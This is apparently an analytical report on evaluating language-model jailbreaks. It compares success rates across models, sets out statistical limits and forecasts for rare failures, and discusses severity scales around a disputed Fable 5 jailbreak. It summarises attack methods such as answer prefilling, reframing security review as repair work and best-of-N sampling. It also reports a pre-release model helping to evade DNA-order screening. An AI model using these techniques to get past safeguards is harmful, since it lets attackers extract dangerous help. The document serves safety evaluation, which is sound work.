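The two studies also covered different subjects. FAR.AI tested the domains on which companies have concentrated their classifiers and extra training. Most of Franco's categories fall outside those domains, and none is specifically about chemical or biological weapons. The clearest overlap is cybersecurity, where tree search and persuasion together succeeded against Fable 5 only four times in more than 1,400 attempts. That rate of 0.28% is about a tenth of its overall rate. Both studies found Fable 5 hard to break on this subject. Similarly, the institute found one model far harder to jailbreak for biological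 misuse than for other harmful topics.

This explanation fits Opus 4.8 less well. It had no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test, yet Franco's refinement attack succeeded on 18.5% of cybersecurity requests. This may be partly because Franco's requests are easier to answer. One is about exploiting a buffer overflow, a software flaw that security courses teach. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out requests with an ordinary legitimate use.

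The difference between static and adaptive attacks explains some of the rest. Franco's fixed disguises almost never worked, which agrees with FAR.AI's zeros, while tree search worked on all three models. But the persuasion attack is also static by FAR.AI's definition, because the attacker never sees a reply, and it worked on Fable 5.1 almost as often as tree search did. FAR.AI has not published a result for Fable 5.1 in this test, so we don't know whether a static attack would now find a universal jailbreak in that model.

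### Tests of the newest models

Later versions need their own tests, as the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 suggests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the testing company's results for 54 models on jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. For three models released in November 2026, the chance that one attempt succeeds is:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
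|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 24 to have an even chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra on biological weapons, and about 11 against Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between Google and OpenAI is much smaller by this measure than on FAR.AI's leaderboard, though Gray Swan tested newer models and counts individual successes.

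Gray Swan also ran a public competition from 16 to 27 November. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About three quarters of the participants never succeeded against any model, but the rest succeeded about 160,000 times in total.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in its test. OpenAI's figure for that model is probably lower than FAR.AI's result would suggest because it counts only the model's trained refusals, without the classifiers around it, and because a developer's test set tends to contain attacks that have worked before.

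According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI describes its safety tests, the company checks the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and attacks it again with newer automated tools. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high-risk. A tester with an ordinary account may therefore face different safeguards from an attacker whose account OpenAI has flagged.

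SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra over about two and a half weeks before the model's launch on 17 November (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One test measured whether the model would help evade the checks that DNA suppliers use to spot orders for dangerous sequences. With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but the same help could still work for a dangerous sequence.

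SecureBio reported the problem to OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. The problem mattered because an attacker might get past the classifiers, and a provider may switch them off for trusted customers. The model could also do a lot of harm without its safeguards. It scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.6% for human experts. A version with no biology safeguards scored 69.8% on the task of evading DNA checks.

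These were direct requests, not jailbreaks, so the 100% refusal rate doesn't show how the model would respond to a determined attacker. Launch test results also don't stay valid indefinitely. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers during October and early November. Most scores barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Such changes help legitimate researchers, but they are also a reason to repeat the jailbreak tests.

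### Open-weight models

The leading open-weight models were much easier to break. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, FAR.AI, 2026) found that the Chinese model gave harmful help in response to only 0.3% of direct requests about chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text each time, the rate rose to as much as 99.4%. The attack works because the model's safeguards depend on the first few words of its answer, a weakness researchers had described in much smaller models in 2024. A company can prevent customers from writing the start of a hosted model's answers, but it can't stop people who run the weights themselves.

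Six months earlier, FAR.AI had tested another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in *Security Stress Test* (2026). Attacks that needed little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. One was a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model that worked unchanged on the new one. The jailbreak also works through DeepSeek's programming interface, so attackers don't need the weights to use it.

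Comparisons between open-weight and closed models should reflect how an attacker would use each. For its safety index, introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis attacked closed models through their developers' own services and ran open-weight models locally without classifiers. An open-weight model that refuses well can therefore rank below a closed model that refuses less reliably but whose developer blocks most dangerous requests.

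The gap matters even to people who study only closed models. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft many of the harmful requests for their leaderboard and the answers on which they based the grading checklists. They had other open-weight models rate the technical requests because closed models often refused.

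## What can a search that finds no jailbreak prove?

Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. Such attacks must therefore rarely work on these models, and a short calculation gives the highest success rate consistent with this result.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a share *p* of all the attacks a tester might try would work, and that the tester draws *n* of them independently at random. The chance that none of them works is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

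(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. With 1,000 draws the limit is 0.3%, or about one attack in 333. If the true rate were higher, a search of this size would find at least one jailbreak more than 95% of the time.

A limit of 0.3% still allows for many jailbreaks. The techniques on FAR.AI's list combine in more than 100 million ways, so if every combination were equally likely to be drawn, about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist without contradicting the result. The limit also assumes that testers recognise every jailbreak they draw. If their judge and screening tests missed half of them, the limit would double to 0.6%.

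The search is much better evidence that Fable 5 is harder to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the 1,000 random attacks were universal. If 1.8% of such attacks were universal on Fable 5 too, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be about 1 in 77 million.

### What the search would cost an attacker

Timm and colleagues convert these rates into dollars by imagining an attacker who works through the candidates in random order. The attacker tries each one on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Survivors get a full test of 103 attempts, which is the number needed to distinguish reliably between a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. The expected cost is roughly

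price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per working jailbreak × correction for near-duplicates.

The correction raises the estimated effort needed to find a jailbreak when the jailbreaks found are variations on one idea, because an attacker is less likely to come up with that particular idea than with any one of several.

When a search finds no jailbreak, it sets no upper limit on how many candidates it would take to find one. After 1,000 candidates failed, the researchers therefore used the rule of three to put the highest plausible success rate at three in 1,000, or one in 333. This gives their figure of more than $14,200. The figure is a lower limit because the true rate could be anything below 0.3%. If the rate is zero, no amount of money would be enough.

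The figure also depends on how the attacker searches. Gemini's median cost across the five domains was $393 with the eight-request screen and $3,300 without it. Yet the $14,200 limit is the same with or without the screen, which suggests that it includes the full 103 attempts on every candidate, at about 41 cents an attempt. An attacker who dropped every failure after eight attempts could test the same number of candidates for about $1,100.

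For Grok 4.5 in biology, even $1,100 is probably too high. FAR.AI's headline cost of $58 for each of Grok's 63 universal jailbreaks implies total spending of about $3,700. The first stage alone took 40,000 attempts, so each attempt cost at most 9 cents. At that price, trying 333 candidates on eight requests each would cost about $240, not far above the $102 to $206 that the researchers estimate for Grok in the other domains. The same $14,200 appears for all 12 combinations of model and domain where the search found nothing, so it can't show which of them is hardest to break.

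These estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues regard the estimates as a relative measure of difficulty for attackers who don't have it.

### Attackers do not choose at random

The rule of three applies only to further attacks drawn in the same way. The 500 attacks that an experienced red-teamer assembled from the same techniques show how much that matters:

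| Model | Random attacks that were universal | Expert's attacks that were universal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 6.3% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% (limit 0.3%) | 0% (limit 0.6%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% (limit 0.3%) | 0% (limit 0.6%) |

Techniques chosen by an expert red-teamer succeeded 12 times as often as randomly chosen ones against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini. The red-teamer favoured techniques with a good record and left out those that seemed likely to fail. If expertise helped as much against Fable 5 as against Gemini, a 0.3% success rate for random techniques would correspond to about 8% for expert-chosen ones.

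The expert's 500 failed attacks make a rate that high very unlikely for that person's attacks. But the 0.6% limit is less reliable than the limit for random attacks, because all 500 reflect one person's habits, and another expert might combine the techniques differently.

Random search is still a useful guide to where a model is weak. Across the ten pairings of a domain with Grok or Gemini, the average success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already exposed. But a random search can't draw an attack based on an idea that isn't on its list, no matter how long it runs, and it doesn't cover adaptive attacks.

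Two kinds of search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 produced very different results. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card says that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those attacks, but the institute expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol after its release and found none.

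Two searches are harder to compare when the safeguards are updated between them. The institute's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem, so it is unclear how much the updates contributed to FAR.AI's later result.

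### What red-team hours measure

Developers often report how many hours people spent attacking a system. If jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate, the rule of three would also apply to time, and a search of *T* hours that found none would limit the rate to 3/*T* per hour. Anthropic's 1,700 hours without a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions would then mean at most one such jailbreak per 570 hours. One person working full-time would take about 14 weeks to put in 570 hours, but a thousand people could do it in under an hour.

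The hours are often rough estimates. Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, from a survey of participants. They paid $50 for each response and almost $3,000 in total, so they had about 60 responses. Cunningham and colleagues also relied on participants to report their own hours.

A count of attempts can miss skilled attackers. Cunningham and colleagues included only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifier, to exclude people who were using the programme for something else. This rule would also exclude an attacker so skilled that the classifier rarely refused their queries.

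Even with an exact total, we still wouldn't know who did the work. The 4,720 hours come to about 26 for each of the estimated 183 active participants. Many of them probably began with the same well-known tricks, so they may have spent much of that time repeating one another's failures. One skilled team with the same total hours could build on what it learned. Access also matters, and testers at the UK AI Security Institute sometimes get inside access that most participants in a public programme lack. A prize attracts only people who think it is worth their time. Someone who could sell a jailbreak for more, or wanted to use it, would have little reason to report it.

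The length of a test can also decide its result. The four people who beat Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 all did so after the fifth day, so a five-day challenge would have ended with no complete break.

Hours of testing are also hard to interpret if the developer changes the safeguards during the test. Each fix may make the system stronger, but most of the hours then apply to earlier versions, and the version customers receive may have had the least testing.

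The time a red team takes to find a jailbreak is more informative when the same team attacks two systems, because differences in skill between teams can't explain the result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two systems, from ten minutes to seven hours, although the testers may have improved between the two tests.

### Small failure rates at scale

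If a developer makes 1,000 jailbreak attempts on its own model and none gets a harmful answer, up to 0.3% of such attempts could still succeed, by the rule of three. If attackers make 100,000 similar attempts in a year, as many as 300 could succeed.

Even if the true rate were one in 10,000, attackers would succeed about 10 times a year, and the developer's test would have a 90% chance of finding nothing. To lower the limit to one expected success a year, the developer would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. Few testers can run that many for every model and every kind of attack, so researchers have looked for ways to forecast the results of large attacks from small tests.

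### Forecasting repeated attempts

One early method came from an attack that makes random changes to a request, such as altering its capital letters, and keeps trying until a version works. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that the share of requests broken within *N* attempts, *S*, roughly followed

−log *S* = *aN*^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the attack. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, 100 attempts broke 41% of requests and 10,000 broke 78%. Those two points give a *b* of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log *S*.

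The researchers fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the result after 10,000, or after 7,200 for attacks using images or sound. The forecasts were wrong by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for models on which the attack eventually did very well. The judge also sometimes counted a failed attempt as a success and stopped the run. When people corrected these errors, the curve appeared to level off, as if the attack had reached a limit.

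Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the fact that some requests are easier to break than others. They assume that the chance of success per attempt varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If *S*(*n*) is the share broken after *n* attempts, the forecast for a larger number *N* is

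*S*(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *S*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*,

where *α* describes how many requests are very hard to break. For example, if 100 attempts break 80% of requests and *α* is 0.4, 1,000 attempts should break about 92%.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. Forecasts of the results at 1,000 attempts, based on the first 100, were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that uses each request's observed success rate. The simpler method does badly because it assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed.

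The same study shows that a test with few attempts can rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Feng and colleagues also warn that *α* may change with a different set of requests.

Longer tests suggest that such forecasts may be too reassuring. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) made 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests to two small Qwen models. The share of requests still unbroken fell increasingly faster than a formula with a fixed exponent, such as *α*, predicts. Biroli's alternative lets the exponent grow roughly in line with log *N*. Biroli fitted it to 300 answers to each of 100 altered versions of each request. It then predicted the share still unbroken after larger numbers of versions, with one answer to each, to within a factor of about 1.2. The method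 of Feng and colleagues was accurate to within a factor of 1.7 to 2.

Biroli also found that the size of the test set can distort the curve. Once attackers have broken nearly all of the 400 requests, the rest of the curve depends on the hardest one. Most experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the input, which requires access to the model's weights. A version that altered characters instead gave similar patterns.

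The judge made an even bigger difference. When people checked a sample from one model, they agreed that an answer was harmful for only 14% of those flagged by the main judge, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The formula worked with either judge, but a developer can't use a good forecast of a bad judge's verdicts to estimate how often the model would give real help.

All three methods need some successes. If a search finds none, *S* is zero and log *S* is undefined, so there is no curve to extend.

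### Forecasting before anything has failed

A method from Anthropic can make forecasts even when every answer in a test was a refusal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability *p* that a prompt will produce a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if the model refused when they tried it. They convert this into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). If ψₙ is the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, then for the most dangerous prompts

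log(1/*n*) ≈ *a*ψₙ + *b*.

This is a straight line, so the researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend the line to a larger number of prompts.

Researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability of a dangerous response among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some misses were very large, so the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that used the average and spread of all the scores.

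Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate from the model's own predictions. Measuring the chance of any useful answer requires generating many answers to each prompt. In a smaller test of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method's predictions of when the worst prompt would work more often than not were correct 75% of the time.

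The forecast depends heavily on which ten prompts score highest. It also relies on future prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. Their method extends the rule of three to much larger numbers of attempts but, like that rule, it doesn't account for new kinds of attack.

### Counting computing power instead of attempts

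Attempts are a poor measure of effort when some cost far more than others. A single step of gradient search may test 128 versions of a prompt, while a template attack sends one. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measure the arithmetic operations that an attack needs. Running a model once takes about

2 × number of weights × number of tokens

operations. For each limit on the number of steps, they plot the share of requests broken, *R*, against the average computing power used per request, *C*. They then report the smallest *C* at which *R* reaches 50%.

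On the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, gradient search needed about 400 trillion operations to reach that point, and templates needed 23 trillion. Both amounts are tiny, since a data-centre chip at full speed can perform hundreds of trillions of operations a second. On Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, template attacks needed about five times as much computing power for the most resistant category of harm as for the least resistant, so an average could hide a category that is easier to attack.

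These curves cover only the budgets that the researchers tested and can't be used to predict results at larger ones. The tests used small open-weight models and at most ten steps, with no attacks designed for a particular defence. When an attack didn't reach a 50% success rate within ten steps, the researchers recorded the budget it needed as infinite. They did so for gradient search on the version of Tulu 3 trained only on sample answers, although that attack had succeeded on 31% of the requests when it stopped.

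## How serious is a given jailbreak?

A success rate counts every working jailbreak the same, whether it gets an attacker a fact from a textbook or a way into a power station's controls. Severity depends on what the attacker gains. A jailbreak that works once in 1,000 tries could be severe if the answer reveals an unknown flaw in software that banks rely on, while one that works every time is trivial if the answers are already on the web.

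In June 2026, a disagreement about how serious a jailbreak was took Claude Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. Both sides accepted that Amazon's researchers had got the model to do something it would normally refuse.

### How Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The same day, it released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. In the worst case, a jailbreak of Fable 5 could give anyone the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

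Anthropic reported about 1,000 hours of red-teaming with no universal jailbreak, according to CyberScoop. But CNAS, a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic's documentation described a jailbreak by the UK AI Security Institute. It worked on single exchanges within hours and on longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic evidently did not count it as universal.

Soon after the launch, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information from Fable 5 on subjects including cyberattacks and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic added that talking the model out of a refusal does not switch off the separate classifiers. The company was judging the claim by severity,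 since it did not count an answer with no uplift as a jailbreak.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had also got past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

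Officials spent hours on Friday urging Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A company source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. That evening the Commerce Department sent a letter imposing export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

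The evidence is weak for press reports that the White House demanded unbreakable safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) mentions making the models impossible to jailbreak only as "one option" for ending the dispute, and adds that this may not be achievable. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, publicly described a smaller demand, to fix this particular jailbreak or withdraw the model.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He cited a review of "diversion risks", the risk that the technology would reach the wrong hands, in the announcement quoted in Fox Business'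 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Neither remark shows how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them, so the classifier may not have been the only reason the government lifted the controls.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request and believes she was the only outside expert to do so. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account of the paper. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but complied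 when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs.

Moussouris does not consider this a bypass, because defenders need a model to find, fix and test flaws. But Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses.

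Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, described the findings as a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This code may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris described, since one way to check a repair is to try to exploit the flaw.

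Anthropic argued that none of this was unique to Fable 5. It reported that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried could also reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic. About 100 security professionals argued similarly in an open letter. Their support is evidence about what other models can do, but not about the Amazon paper, which Moussouris says her colleagues had not read.

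Sacks said the jailbreak had breached the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's cyber capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his view that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, severity depends on everything the model behind the safeguards can do, not just on what one demonstration extracted.

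Weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's test, so the test cannot show whether the technique would also uncover flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Finding out would require using the technique on code that contains such flaws, and neither Moussouris nor Anthropic describes doing so. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but the comparison it reports covers only the flaws in Amazon's paper.

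### Claims that rest on one side's word

Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be partly true, because Anthropic was arguing at the time that the finding did not justify a recall.

Two other claims came from unnamed people. We Got This Covered, an entertainment news site, reported that, according to a White House official, the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings. That would show that the technique worked, but not that it gave attackers anything new. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. According to Nolan, Semafor could not establish what evidence supported it, and Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese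 access with the company.

Anthropic's claims about its fix are also self-reported. It says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that anything that still gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations on that technique, or how much harm the original could have done.

Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Confirmation from CAISI would be striking because the same department had ordered the restrictions, but for now the claim rests on Anthropic's account of its own safeguards. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) also credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, a claim that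 does not appear in Anthropic's post.

The repair had a cost that Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifier but unlocks only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of such behaviours.

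Suppose a developer blocks harmful requests and, as a precaution, some related harmless ones. A minor jailbreak gets a user answers only to the harmless requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets them some of the harmful information, and a universal one gets them answers to any blocked request.

Anthropic puts every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in the minor category. That depends on where the company draws the line between harmless and harmful requests, and it published a detailed list of cyber categories only after the model had returned. The list has four:

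- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are dangerous but also part of professional security testing.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find.
- Benign uses include debugging and repairing simple flaws.

Fable 5's classifiers should block everything in the first two categories, and they also block much of the third as a safety margin. Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained fits the last two categories. The exploit code is harder to place. Weaker models could also exploit the flaw it targeted, but exploit development is on the high-risk list, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits.

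### Anthropic's severity scale

With the list, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or for help that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
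- **Breadth:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took specialists months to develop, or that a trusted person has kept confidential, can score 0.

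The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor can raise the level but not lower it, and might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software, no fix was likely soon, or the jailbreak became more dangerous when combined with others.

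If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without considering how broad, easy or well known it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from each end of the scale. A public prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of cyberattack rates CJS-4, and a jailbreak that produces a textbook database attack rates CJS-0.

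Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool built into a vast number of programs, to show how a jailbreak's rating can change even when the model does the same thing. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that leads a model to the flaw at that time, when no other tool can find it, and rates that jailbreak as severe. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0 because every security scanner detects the flaw.

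A small disagreement about capability gain, the first axis of the scale, could move the Amazon jailbreak's rating by more than one level. If Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in the report, the gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0. If the technique gave even a small gain, the other axes would count too. Discoverability would be high because the wording was simple and soon public, though the manual steps would lower the score for ease.

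### The axes proposed at CNAS

On 26 June, shortly before Anthropic published its draft scale, CNAS proposed that the US government assess jailbreaks itself, also on four axes. These partly overlap with Anthropic's.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the extracted help is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests or tasks the technique works on | Breadth | Universality |
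| Whether it survives long conversations and agent tasks | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much work it takes to mount an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How many people can get or reproduce it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that works for only one exchange may get an attacker a fact, while one that keeps working as an agent carries out a long task could get them a finished attack. CNAS's universality axis also covers jailbreaks that work across several fields, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks.

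CNAS does not propose a formula for combining the axes. It recommends that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and match the response to the risk. The government could ask for a fix, restrict access to verified users, or cut off public access. It could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which might do more good if the dangerous information is already out.

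In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system for grading jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

### Who should do the scoring?

A developer that rates a jailbreak of its own model has a reason to rate it low, since a high rating could mean an expensive repair or a recall. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining the scoring system for flaws in their own products, and would prefer an independent standards group to run the scale. Anthropic's rule that assessors can't lower a level gives some protection, but assessors still use judgement to set the scores that produce the level, so a developer could reach CJS-0 just by deciding that the capability gain is zero.

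Having the government rate a jailbreak's severity would not remove the problem. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court over being designated a supply-chain risk when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the order, while Sacks denied any link to the earlier dispute. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so outsiders might doubt its rating too.

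CNAS's proposal to try each jailbreak on several companies' models would help, because it replaces an argument about motives with a test that others can repeat. Such a test in June would have checked Anthropic's central claim within days. The assessor would also need to publish enough of the result for people outside the government and the company to judge it.

### When other tools catch up

Both schemes give a low rating to a jailbreak that unlocks only what people can already get elsewhere. This is a sensible way to decide what to repair first, because blocking one source of a widely available answer does little to protect anyone. The low rating also lets defenders use the model for work that attackers can already do with other tools.

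But a rating can fall without anyone becoming safer. Log4Shell became less dangerous because defenders learned about it, repaired their software and built scanners to find what they had missed. If a rival company instead releases a model that finds the same kind of undiscovered flaw on request, the capability gain from jailbreaking Fable 5 also drops to zero, even though attackers have more help than before. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open-weight models has the same weakness.

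A jailbreak's severity rating also depends on which tools the jailbroken model is compared with. Models that haven't been jailbroken are a fair baseline, and Anthropic used them in June when it said other models could find the Amazon flaws without any bypass. If jailbroken rivals also counted, three companies with equally capable models could each rate a jailbreak of their own model as harmless because the other two models could be jailbroken to do the same thing. A rating also needs a date and a list of the tools compared, so that others can tell when it is outdated.

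### Small jailbreaks that add up

An attacker can collect narrow jailbreaks. Suppose each one unlocks a random tenth of the tasks that a model should refuse. The share that *k* of them unlock together is

1 − 0.9^*k*,

which reaches 90% with 22 jailbreaks. Each of the 22 would score low on breadth, yet the attacker would have nearly everything a universal jailbreak provides. Finding and testing 22 jailbreaks takes more work than using one, and the developer may repair some of them along the way.

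Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a jailbreak's severity level if it can be combined with other unrepaired ones, but leaves this to their discretion. It works only if they know about the other jailbreaks. Someone who sees only the reports on one company's model will miss an attack that uses a second company's model for the remaining steps. CNAS's axes rate one jailbreak at a time and have no rule for combinations, but the central office it proposes would receive reports on every company's models and could notice jailbreaks that work together.

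Neither scheme has an axis for where people use the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. CVSS base scores similarly measure how bad a flaw could be, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or can reach the affected machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using them to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and now uses a decision process that takes such circumstances into account.

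## What evidence would justify a strong assurance?

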